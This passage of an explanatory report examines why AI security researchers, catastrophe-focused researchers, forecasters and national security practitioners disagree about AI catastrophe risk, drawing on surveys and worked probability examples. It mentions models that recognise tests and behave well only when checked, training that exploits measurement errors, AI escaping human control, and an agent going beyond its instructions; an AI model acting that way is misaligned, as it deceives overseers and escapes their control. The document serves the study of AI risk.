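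He then distinguishes the security mindset from "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking them one by one. An ordinary paranoid who fears that someone will steal a file of passwords hides the file, then encrypts it, then hides the key. Someone with a security mindset stops storing passwords. The computer keeps only a hash of each one, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse, and compares it with the hash of whatever the user types. A thief who reads the file still doesn't have the passwords, so the system no longer relies on the assumption that nobody will ever read it.

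Yudkowsky applies this to an AI system that improves itself overnight while its programmers sleep. When a colleague told him that it was unlikely to improve fast enough to be dangerous, Yudkowsky replied that the design shouldn't depend on guessing the speed correctly. The system should measure its own improvement and pause beyond a set limit until a person approves, so that it is safe whether the change takes a month or a millisecond. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the sequel, adds that this way of thinking matters most for new kinds of system, because their builders have to invent their own practices and software. Someone building a simple website can follow established practices and reuse software that others have checked.

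Some people who know security well agree with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Security Mindset*, a professional who has attacked and defended computer systems since 2000 argues that many security lessons carry over to alignment, beginning with the lesson that a system won't be secure by accident. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Comment on Eliezer Yudkowsky’s AGI Ruin*, likens Yudkowsky's thinking to that of very good security professionals and calls him something like an "AI redteamer", someone who looks for ways a system could fail. Ladish adds that Yudkowsky may be wrong about some of the failures. This reservation is important because a good red team finds possible failures but doesn't determine how likely they are.

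Yudkowsky's advice about the overnight system is also advice about design, and people can follow it without believing that disaster is likely. An engineer who builds a bridge to carry ten times the expected traffic doesn't expect that much traffic. The security mindset will make someone's risk estimate too high if they treat the worst case that a designer should plan for as a forecast.

In *My Objections to "We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope (2023) argues that intuitions from computer security are a poor guide to machine learning. Small changes often ruin a security system. For example, adding random text to a password before hashing it protects against some attacks, but adding it afterwards is nearly useless. Neural networks tolerate much larger changes. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a model with little loss of performance, or combine the skills of two models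 by adding up the changes training made to their parameters. Making a model larger often makes it more robust, whereas larger software is usually harder to secure.

Pope mainly objects that ordinary training has no adversary. Attackers will study a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks and soon get past it nearly every time. But he argues that the training process will not adapt to defeat a method that gives an AI system good values 99% of the time, so such a method would come close to solving the problem. He accepts that users attack models on purpose and that a misaligned AI would itself be an adversary, but he doesn't think alignment research is adversarial from the start just because it might create one.

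This is a good reply to anyone who assumes every AI system is an enemy, but it doesn't fully answer MIRI's dialogue, where the danger comes from search rather than hostility. Training searches for whatever scores well, and sometimes a model scores well by exploiting a mistake in how its trainers measure success.

The 99% figure is also less comforting if the method is used many times. For example, if companies trained 100 powerful systems and each had an independent 1% chance of turning out badly, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. That may not matter if people can contain a single bad system, perhaps with help from the good ones. It could also be hard to know that the method works 99% of the time, because models increasingly recognise tests and a system with bad values might behave well whenever someone checks.

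The two men agree that nobody should build a hostile AI and then try to defend against it, but they disagree about how easily ordinary training could produce one by mistake. That is a machine learning question that experiments can address, and either man could change his mind about it without a different professional background. The dispute also doesn't follow the usual division between the two groups, because the pessimist is the one who borrows from computer security.

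### Selection, incentives and social circles

Career choice alone could produce a large gap between professions, because someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in 10,000 is unlikely to spend a career trying to prevent it. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 young engineers put the risk at 10% and the other 900 put it at 0.1%. If 20 of the first group and nine of the second go into catastrophe research, the median estimate will be 10% in that field and 0.1% among everyone else. This hundredfold gap would exist even if nobody's work had changed their estimate.

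These numbers are invented, but this kind of selection is plausible on both sides. *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* points out that the security industry also attracts people who already believe in the problem, especially people who want to break into systems. But their belief concerns attacks by humans, and may have little effect on what they think about misaligned AI. We also can't infer from selection who is right. The 100 worried engineers might have been easily frightened or might have understood the arguments sooner.

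Incentives are harder to assess. Warnings of disaster make security researchers more important and better paid, and lc argues that they also help their reputations, because people remember the warnings that came true and forget most of those that didn't, while nobody gets credit for predicting that a company would be fine. Catastrophe-focused researchers might benefit similarly, since their funding and status depend on other people taking the risk seriously. But lc doesn't accuse them of exaggerating for money. He describes those he has met as extraordinarily sincere and says their funding is mostly unrelated to how obvious the danger is.

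Self-interest could explain low estimates as well as high ones. If alignment researchers gain from high estimates, AI companies gain from low ones, because customers and regulators prefer safe products. Companies that sell protection against today's attacks gain when buyers worry about those attacks instead of superintelligence. When the head of an AI company gives a high estimate, as Dario Amodei did, critics can call it a way to advertise how powerful the product is. Because self-interest can explain any estimate, it doesn't help us judge which estimate is right. It would be more informative to see whether people's estimates change after they move to an employer with different interests.

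Differences in social circles show up more clearly in the data. Ties to effective altruism were far more common among the XPT's experts than among its superforecasters, and most of Field's safety researchers came through one fellowship. Colleagues who read and discuss the same essays tend to agree, whether the essays are right or wrong, so 20 such people who all say 10% provide less evidence than 20 people who reached that figure separately. Security researchers have their own conferences and customs, so the same caution applies if they all dismiss the risk.

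Surveys can add further selection bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists this bias among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the effects of question wording and of numbers respondents have already seen. It suggests that surveying the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise. Such surveys could also show whether people's estimates already differed before they entered a profession or changed afterwards.

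### How much people in the same profession disagree

If background were the main cause of disagreement, people in the same profession should mostly agree with each other. LEAP allows a partial check. Murphy and colleagues asked its experts for a range as well as a best guess on many questions. They attributed 49% of the total variation in the forecasts to individual experts' uncertainty about their own answers and 51% to disagreement between experts. Profession explained little of that disagreement, since differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy were small and rarely statistically significant.

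For example, when experts forecast the chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, a quarter of them answered below about 30% and another quarter above about 81%. Yet answers were similar overall across professional categories, so knowing that someone was an economist rather than a computer scientist would have told you very little about their forecast.

The main limitation of LEAP's evidence on this question is that its panel has no separate category for security or alignment researchers. The variance figures also come from its first three waves, which asked about AI progress and its effects on science and society, not about catastrophe. A person's training might affect their forecast of human extinction much more than their forecast of electricity use.

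Field's data are more directly relevant. A rough calculation from his published averages and group sizes suggests that profession accounts for about a fifth of the variation in whether people think catastrophic risks are overstated. The rest is disagreement among people in the same profession. Profession would explain more of the variation if the sample had included more safety researchers. In a group split evenly between safety researchers and academics, with the same averages and the same spread within each profession, it would account for nearly 40%.

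In Field's survey, people who wanted advanced AI built soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the statement that we can always turn AIs off, while people who never wanted it built gave 1.8. That 1.6-point gap is almost the same as the one between academics and safety researchers. This could mean that a person's general view of AI matters as much as their job, although someone who thinks AI is easy to switch off also has less reason to oppose building it.

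The XPT's AI experts and the national security practitioners also disagreed widely within each group when asked for probabilities. Background may well explain why alignment researchers are more worried on average than other people who work on AI, though the best direct evidence for that comes from seven people. Background doesn't explain why colleagues with similar training disagree so much, or why Nicholas Carlini, a specialist in attacking machine learning systems, changed his view of AI risk without changing his profession.

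## Does the time horizon explain the difference?

Security researchers mostly deal with attacks that are possible now or soon, while catastrophe researchers often write about AI systems that nobody has built yet. Their risk estimates might differ because the estimates cover different periods, because the two groups expect advanced AI at different dates, or because they expect danger to follow its arrival at different speeds. People can agree on any one of these and still disagree on the others.

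The evidence again comes from superforecasters, AI safety researchers and national security practitioners, not from AI security researchers.

### Converting a risk from one deadline to another

To convert a risk estimate from one deadline to another, we need to assume how the risk is spread over time. The simplest assumption is a constant yearly rate, meaning that the chance of disaster is the same each year if none has happened yet.

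Suppose that in mid-2026 someone estimates a 5% risk of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2050. That leaves a 95% chance of getting through the next 24.5 years without one, equivalent to a constant risk of about 0.21% a year. At that rate, the risk by the end of 2100, 74.5 years away, is 1 − 0.95^(74.5/24.5), or about 14%.

LEAP's experts gave a lower figure for 2100. In the Forecasting Research Institute's rapid-progress scenario, their median estimates for an AI catastrophe were 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. That increase implies a yearly risk of about 0.11% after 2050, half the earlier rate. Their medians for slow progress, 1% and 2%, also imply that the yearly risk halves after 2050.

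Some of this may be rounding, since people like to answer 5% or 10% and few would write 14%. The medians for the two dates may also come from different people. But a falling yearly risk makes sense if the danger is greatest while AI is new and changing quickly. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that fast progress is risky because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. Anyone who thinks governments and society will have adapted by 2050 should expect less risk afterwards.

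A forecaster's estimate of the yearly risk can also fall without the world becoming safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she sees a 13% chance that advanced AI poses a 2% risk of catastrophe every year, and an 87% chance that it poses none. Her overall estimate would be about 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, matching the panel's medians. The yearly risk is constant in both cases, but each year without a catastrophe makes the dangerous case less likely. If none has happened by the end of 2050, she should have lowered that case's probability from 13% to about 8%.

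Different time horizons can't account for the gaps in the forecasting studies, because everyone in them answered for the same dates. They also can't explain why Evan Hubinger's extinction estimate is so much higher than those of most of the national security practitioners, since his covers ten years and theirs cover 50.

The choice of deadline affects how large a disagreement looks. In the XPT, the AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only eight times for 2100. The experts' medians imply about the same yearly risk before and after 2050, while the superforecasters' imply a yearly risk six or seven times higher after 2050. If the superforecasters expect much of the danger to come later, the two groups might agree about the risk over a long enough period.

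### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The Forecasting Research Institute studied this in April and May 2023, in a follow-up to the XPT. The project was an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published them in 2025.

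The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. They also recruited a concerned group of 11 people whom they expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well, and the search for them began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The concerned group represents catastrophe-focused researchers fairly well, but we can learn little from the size of the gap between the groups, because the organisers chose people who disagreed.

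Some readers of the XPT suspected that its participants hadn't engaged closely enough with each other's arguments. This time the sceptics had a reading list on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the organisers asked them to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

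Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as human extinction or a collapse that keeps either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
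| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six credited how governments and the public responded to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4, and one of them went from 60% to 30% partly for that reason. Another lowered their estimate after finding that the record of *Homo sapiens* driving other human species to extinction was less bleak than they had thought.

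Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. A tenth sceptic only corrected a typing error. The group's average fell slightly while its median rose, so the group did not clearly move towards the other side.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the groups converged so little, because Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. By the end, the most worried sceptic's estimate (2%) was close to that of the least worried member of the concerned group (2.4%).

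### A thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider class of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years. These included extinction caused by AI or by people using it, the loss of more than half the world's population, and a fall in well-being so severe that people in the typical country would rate their lives below 4 out of 10, compared with about 5.7 in 2020–2022. The concerned group's median implied a 40% chance of at least one of these outcomes, and the sceptics' implied 30%.

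80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) presented this as evidence that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next 1,000 years. After eight weeks of disagreement, the two groups were much closer on this question, but it covered both a longer period and a wider range of outcomes, and either change could have narrowed the gap. The groups also estimated the probability of the wider range of outcomes before 2100, so we can examine each change separately.

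| What they forecast | Concerned group | Sceptics | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 20 |
| Wider class of bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Wider class over 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

The answer depends on how we measure the gap. The wider definition accounted for most of the fall in the ratio between the two groups' estimates, cutting it from 167 to 4.6, and the longer period then cut it to 1.3. In percentage points, however, the wider definition increased the gap from 20 to 27, and only the longer period narrowed it. The published results don't include a forecast for existential catastrophe alone over 1,000 years, so we can't tell how the longer period would have changed the gap by itself.

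The wider definition also reduced the ratio, partly because the two groups were worried about different disasters. Very low well-being accounts for about 6.5 of the sceptics' 7.6 percentage points, and extinction for less than 0.1. Most of the 6.5 points come from people using AI to do great harm, for instance by creating a worldwide surveillance state. The concerned group gave extinction about 15% by 2100 and very low well-being about 3%.

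The difference in timing is clearer over the longer period. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the chance that one of the bad outcomes would happen before 2100, between 2100 and 2200, and between 2200 and 3023. We can convert each answer into a yearly risk, assuming none of the outcomes has happened by the start of the period.

| Period | Concerned group's forecast | Implied yearly risk | Sceptics' forecast | Implied yearly risk |
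|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 0.56% | 7.6% | 0.10% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 0.05% | 12% | 0.14% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 0.002% | 20% | 0.03% |

The concerned group's estimate of yearly risk falls by more than 90% after 2100. They seem to think that this century will largely decide the outcome, either because AI causes a disaster or because people learn to live with it safely. The sceptics' estimate rises slightly in the 22nd century, when it is about three times the concerned group's.

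These yearly figures are rough. Medians for separate questions need not add up to 100%, and the sceptics' medians for the three periods, plus their 70% chance of no bad outcome, total about 110%. Many participants in both groups also stressed that they had little confidence in forecasts so far ahead. Still, the difference in timing is too large for this imprecision to explain. The concerned group placed nearly all its risk before 2100, while the sceptics placed most of theirs afterwards.

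### When advanced AI will arrive

Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive don't seem to explain why the sceptics placed the danger later. Their median chance of "powerful AI" by 2100 was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. Rosenberg and colleagues defined powerful AI as AI that surpasses human mental performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

If an AI-caused existential catastrophe requires powerful AI, dividing each group's risk estimate by its estimated chance of powerful AI gives its estimate of the risk if such AI arrives. That estimate is about 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. The gap is as wide as before, so doubts about whether powerful AI will arrive this century explain almost none of it.

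The groups could still have expected powerful AI at opposite ends of the century. The XPT gives some idea of how much such a difference would matter. Its median AI expert expected advanced AI by 2046 and its median superforecaster by 2060, which leaves 54 and 40 years of exposure to it before 2100. If both expected the same small yearly risk after its arrival, the expert's estimate for 2100 should be about a third higher, but the gaps the XPT found were far larger.

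By 2026 the difference in dates had nearly disappeared. In the eighth wave of LEAP, from 20 April to 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

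The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. With that included, the experts' medians imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% × 50%), rising to 50% only in the late 2050s.

The superforecasters also expected nearer milestones slightly sooner than the experts did. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts said 2030. The two groups gave nearly identical answers when they rated AI's likely importance to society in 2040 on a ten-level scale. Experts gave AI a 24% chance of ranking with agriculture and an 11% chance of ranking with the rise of humans, while superforecasters gave 23% and 8.5%.

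The published results don't show whether the superforecasters' estimates for catastrophe have also risen to match the experts'. If they have, expected arrival dates for advanced AI might have mattered more in 2022 than the XPT's medians suggest.

The national security practitioners expect human-level AI much sooner than LEAP's experts do. Their median best guess was 2032, and the median respondent was 90% confident that it would exist by 2040, according to Mariami Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. LEAP's experts gave AGI about a 20% chance by 2039 (80% × 25%). The two surveys defined the technology differently, but the gap is still very large. Tkeshelashvili, in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, calls the practitioners' early dates perhaps the survey's most important finding.

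Yet respondents gave these early dates alongside very low estimates for extinction within 50 years, a period that would include almost four decades of AI that significantly surpasses humans. A typical respondent must therefore have some reason other than the time horizon for thinking extinction unlikely.

The expected arrival date of AGI affects a risk estimate more when the estimate covers a shorter period. Suppose that extinction would require AGI. Someone who accepts the LEAP experts' dates sees less than a 20% chance of AGI within ten years. To share Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for extinction in that time, they would have to think that AGI, if it arrived, would probably kill everyone within those ten years. Someone who expects AGI by 2032 could reach 10% while giving humanity at least an 80% chance of surviving the same period if AGI arrives. Dates may therefore explain why many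 AI experts would find Hubinger's estimate too high, but they don't explain why the practitioners' estimates are so much lower than his.

### How quickly danger would follow

In the adversarial collaboration, the two groups disagreed most about timing when forecasting what would happen after powerful AI existed. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power relative to people as people had relative to other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". The Forecasting Research Institute lists the long delay that sceptics expect between powerful AI and AI dominance among the topics that need more research.

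The sceptics expected the delay partly because they thought some important tasks would still need people long after AI had mastered most others, as had happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would improve more slowly than AI's mental abilities. Their median estimate of the chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely was about 20%, compared with 4% in the concerned group. One sceptic, given the alias James, said he would see the risk very differently if the question were about the 22nd century or later. He thought it would take time to build a superintelligence, more time for it to become misaligned, and a long time for it to try to kill everyone.

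Members of the concerned group replied that AI might not need robots, since it could act through computers or bribe and blackmail people. They also expected AI to speed up its own development. A sceptic with the alias Kim doubted this. Kim pointed out that books helped people write more books and computer chips helped engineers design better chips, yet neither led to explosive growth. Kim added that AI companies employed only a few hundred top researchers, although the world had millions of very able people. If those companies saw so little benefit in hiring more, an AI researcher of equal ability and cost might not change much.

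Xander, from the concerned group, answered that companies couldn't easily hire those millions of people, because they would have to find them, persuade them to change careers and spend years training them. Xander added that an AI researcher could be copied at once and might cost a tiny fraction of a salary. Another sceptic, Dean, objected that the copies would need data centres, which take time and money to build, and that an AI with human-level ability wouldn't immediately invent a faster way to build those centres.

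Kim and Xander disagreed less than they first appeared to. Kim accepted that things would be different if AI researchers became more cost-effective than people, which is what Xander expected. LEAP's definition of AGI leaves this open, since it includes systems that cost up to five times as much as human workers. Two forecasters could therefore agree that AGI will arrive in 2047 and still disagree about whether it would transform AI research within months or over several decades.

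The speed of change also affects how much warning people get. LEAP's panellists disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective measures before one killed 10% of humanity. In the foreword to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey of national security practitioners, Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner write that respondents were similarly divided over whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered. They add that respondents named speed of response as the biggest gap in defending against AI threats. A practitioner who expects clear warnings and a competent response could believe that human-level AI will arrive in 2032 and still put the probability of extinction far below 1%.

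The speed of AI progress made a fivefold difference to the LEAP experts' median estimate of the risk of a catastrophe by 2100, but the two groups in the collaboration differed by a factor of 167. The comparison is imperfect because LEAP's scenarios describe AI progress only up to 2030, whereas the sceptics also considered how slowly society would adopt AI afterwards.

Even a very long delay probably wouldn't explain the whole gap. Suppose both groups agreed that existential catastrophe by 2100 had a 25% chance of happening if AI displaced humans as the main force in the world by then, and no chance otherwise. The concerned group's estimate of 20% would then imply an 80% chance of AI displacing humans by 2100, while the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% would imply a chance of about one in 200. That would be a very confident forecast from people who put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at 90%.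 More likely, many sceptics also doubt that an AI with that much power would destroy humanity, and some participants said they wouldn't necessarily consider its rise a bad outcome.

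## Do different threat models explain the difference?

Two researchers can agree on how likely AI is to fail badly and still disagree about whether the failure would kill millions of people. A threat model describes both how a failure would start and what could stop it from growing. Security-focused researchers tend to picture attackers with limited skill and money, and defenders who repair the damage and learn from it. Catastrophe-focused researchers tend to picture an AI system more capable than the people trying to contain it. This difference fits the available estimates better than professional background or time horizon does, although the estimates again come from national security practitioners and forecasters, not from AI security researchers.

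### Four routes to catastrophe

People could use AI to cause a catastrophe on purpose, for instance by making a pathogen. AI could fail in a critical system and cause one by accident. An AI system could suddenly escape human control and act against people. Or people could gradually hand over decisions to AI until they could no longer take them back.

An accident involving nuclear weapons could kill millions. In the 2026 survey of national security practitioners by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the 42 people who answered an optional section on these weapons feared unintended use more than a deliberate strike. One imagined a false warning from an AI system rushing leaders into a decision during a crisis. When ranking the three greatest AI-related risks to nuclear weapons systems, 62% included mistaken or ambiguous AI recommendations, and the same share included automation bias (trusting a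 machine's answer too readily) when time is short.

Growiec and Prettner (2026) argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that competition could be enough to cause gradual surrender, even without an AI system that seeks power. A company that waits for slow human decisions would lose business to one that lets AI decide, and the same pressure would act on the whole economy. They expect the handover to be irreversible because AI's abilities would grow much faster than people's. Formal rules might not prevent the handover. Among the practitioners, 96% said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but a commander who always follows the machine's advice has in practice handed over that decision.

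Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, divide the risks slightly differently, into misuse, misalignment and "systemic" harm from AI's spread through society. They treat accidents as something that makes all three worse. They also warn that the categories overlap, citing an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category. Suppose a criminal gang tells an AI agent to disable one hospital's computers, and the agent goes further than the gang intended and brings down a national health network. That would be misuse, loss of control and a failure in a critical system at once.

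### Splitting a risk estimate in two

To add up the routes, we have to count each possible future only once. One way is to sort futures by which of the four kinds of serious failure happens first. If a catastrophe can't happen without at least one such failure, its total probability is:

P(catastrophe) = the sum, over all routes, of P(route) × P(catastrophe | route)

The vertical bar means "given". For each route, we multiply the chance that it comes first by the chance of a catastrophe if it does, and add the four results. The table shows this calculation with invented numbers for two imaginary people, a sceptic and a pessimist, who are estimating the chance that AI kills more than ten million people before 2050.

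| Failure that comes first | Chance of this, according to both | Chance of catastrophe if it happens: sceptic | Chance of catastrophe if it happens: pessimist | Added to sceptic's total | Added to pessimist's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | 30% | 1% | 10% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Accident in a critical system | 20% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Sudden loss of control | 10% | 3% | 30% | 0.3% | 3% |
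| Gradual surrender of decisions | 20% | 1% | 10% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Total | 80% | | | 0.9% | 9% |

Both people put the chance of a serious failure at 80%, and they agree about which kind is most likely. The pessimist's estimate of the risk of catastrophe is still ten times the sceptic's, because she thinks each failure is ten times as likely to end in one. A serious failure that killed few people would surprise neither of them and would be only weak evidence for the sceptic's view.

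Leaving out a route to catastrophe lowers the total risk estimate. Growiec and Prettner consider only AI takeovers, and note that accidents and misuse would make the full risk greater. Splitting an estimate into steps can also distort it, since people may forget that later steps become more likely once earlier ones have happened. In a reply to comments on *draft report on existential risk from power seeking ai*, its author accepts that such errors are a concern, but adds that not splitting a claim into steps can hide how many things must go wrong.

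### What the practitioners' numbers imply

The median practitioner gave a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. For a catastrophe that kills more than ten million people before 2050, the commonest answers lay between 1% and 5%. Take someone who says 33% and 3%. Her total can't be smaller than the part that comes from loss of control, so:

33% × P(catastrophe | loss of control) ≤ 3%

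Dividing 3% by 33% gives about 9%, so she must put the chance of catastrophe given loss of control at or below that. If she attributes two of her three percentage points to misuse alone, one point is left for loss of control, and that chance falls to about 3%.

Another person might also put the chance of losing control at 33% but think it would lead to such a catastrophe 60% of the time. That gives him 33% × 60%, or about 20%, before he adds any other routes to catastrophe. His estimate of the catastrophe is nearly seven times hers, even though they agree on the chance of losing control.

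Both respondents are hypothetical. The 33% is a group median, the 3% is an illustrative value from the most common range, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't report how individuals paired their answers. The middle half of the answers on loss of control ran from 15% to 75%. Someone who combined 3% with 15% could put the chance of catastrophe given loss of control at no more than 20%, while someone who combined 3% with 75% could put it at no more than 4%.

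The phrase "outside human control" is a bigger problem, because respondents could read it loosely. Suppose the first person's 33% consists of a 30% chance that an AI system escapes only briefly, before engineers shut it down, and a 3% chance of a permanent loss of control. She might consider the brief escapes harmless but put the chance of catastrophe after a permanent loss at 60%. Her estimate of the risk of catastrophe from loss of control would then be only 1.8%. She would agree with the second person about what follows a permanent loss of control, but not about how likely it is. A survey could separate these cases by asking how likely a permanent loss of control is and then what would follow it.

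Similarly, the sceptics and worried experts in the adversarial collaboration agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century but disagreed about what would follow.

### Can defence keep up with attack?

For deliberate misuse, the chance of catastrophe depends partly on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Of the 42 practitioners who answered the survey's cybersecurity section, 57% expected AI to shift the balance towards attackers. In the section on chemical and biological weapons, which only 25 people answered, 52% thought AI favours attack and 12% thought it favours defence.

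The cybersecurity group was also hopeful about defence. 81% chose all of the listed options when asked which defensive abilities AI was most likely to improve over the next five years. They could hold this view and still worry about attacks, since both sides can improve while attackers improve sooner. Respondents most often named the speed of attacks as a leading challenge, followed by how little skill an attacker would need.

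An advantage for attackers does not necessarily lead to mass death. One respondent doubted that AI would break security, but expected it to be "highly efficient at finding and exploiting the gaps endemic to most organizations". Others thought the most likely victims were underfunded water, power and municipal services. Such attacks could be frequent and very expensive without killing anywhere near ten million people. Defenders can also patch millions of machines within days, which limits how long attackers can exploit any one weakness.

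A biological attack is harder to recover from, because a pathogen copies itself and vaccines take time to make and distribute. But making a pathogen also involves physical work. The practitioners who answered the section on biological weapons broadly accepted that AI can already design pathogens but disagreed about how much this matters. One wrote that growing, storing and spreading a pathogen is a much greater obstacle than designing it. The laboratory trial in which few beginners succeeded, with or without language models, supports that view for beginners, but it provides little evidence about a government programme with trained staff.

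Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument that the balance between attack and defence also changes with how much each side invests, rather than being a fixed property of a technology. In *Which Future?* (2026), Michael Nielsen gives the example of fire safety, on which the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year by 2014. The money went on safer materials, building codes and detection, and nobody tried to make matches that couldn't burn houses down.

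However, fire safety took a long time to develop, and Nielsen worries that institutions build defences of this kind slowly, while AI could reveal new threats as fast as the technology advances. The practitioners share some of this worry, and 59% chose speed of response as one of the main gaps in defence.

### Would a smaller disaster come first?

Defenders learn most from attacks and accidents they survive. Nielsen points out that airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in 50 years, partly because a crash immediately costs airlines and manufacturers a lot of money. He thinks this kind of learning works poorly when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on people outside the transaction, as with air pollution. He expects many harms from very advanced AI to resemble asbestos and pollution more than plane crashes.

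Disagreement about whether a smaller disaster will come first could produce very different estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 20% if no smaller disaster comes first, and 2% if one does and leads to strong protective measures. Someone who expects a smaller disaster first in 90% of futures would estimate the overall risk at 3.8%. Someone who expects this in only 10% of futures would estimate it at 18.2%, nearly five times as much, even though they agree on how well protection works.

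Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked the practitioners whether reliable warning signs would precede AI with human-level abilities in all domains. 39% were confident, 39% were sceptical, and only 5% were very confident. Several respondents added that the government has no process for turning a warning into a decision. A warning lowers the risk only if someone acts on it, so a person who expects plenty of warnings but a slow government might still give a high risk estimate.

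### A human attacker or a more capable one

Human attackers often fail even when they have money, time and the intent to do great harm. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) describes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s and whose leaders wanted to bring about the apocalypse. The cult ran chemical and biological weapons programmes, and police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill, in theory, more than four million people, but the cult's attacks killed only dozens.

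A security researcher could reasonably find this reassuring, because it shows how much can go wrong between having a weapon and using it well. Nielsen fears that AI will remove this protection by increasing "the supply of apocalyptic competence". Both conclusions fit the history, but they differ on whether future attackers will still be limited by their own mistakes.

The attacker's ability also affects how much protection several layers of defence provide. Suppose three safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, as they might in an ordinary accident, all three fail only 0.1% of the time. But if any adversary able to defeat one can also defeat the others, the combined failure rate is 10%, a hundred times higher. A person who imagines accidents or clumsy criminals may therefore trust the same defences far more than someone who imagines an AI system that understands all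 of them.

### Dangerous knowledge without rogue AI

Nielsen thinks both sides pay too much attention to whether AI will escape human control. He starts from the claim that deep knowledge of nature serves both good and bad purposes. For example, knowing how to get a virus past the immune system can help researchers deliver gene therapy, but it could also help someone make a more dangerous virus.

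Developers can try to keep a model from giving dangerous help, but Nielsen considers such restrictions fragile. The training data for Evo 2, a biological model from the Arc Institute, excludes all viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. But its developers released the model openly, and Nielsen thinks others could easily undo the restriction with further training. He cites an experiment in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open language model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

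He then supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, makes science ten or a hundred times faster. This faster research might uncover what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could end humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "vulnerable world hypothesis" for the idea that such technologies exist. Experts have been wrong about nature before. In 1954 American scientists expected a thermonuclear bomb test to yield six megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave.

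If Nielsen is right, someone who puts the chance of rogue AI at zero can't conclude that the existential risk is also zero, because people could use the dangerous knowledge themselves. He regards a rogue superintelligence as one example of a wider problem, which is too much destructive power that nobody can defend against. Making AI obedient wouldn't solve that problem, and he argues that much alignment work makes it worse by helping companies sell more capable systems sooner.

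Nielsen acknowledges that nobody has found a recipe for ruin, and his examples suggest that knowledge is often not enough. At least two people worked out plausible designs for home-made nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but the necessary uranium or plutonium remained hard to get. If an AI system discovered a terrible weapon, building it might likewise require rare materials or a large factory.

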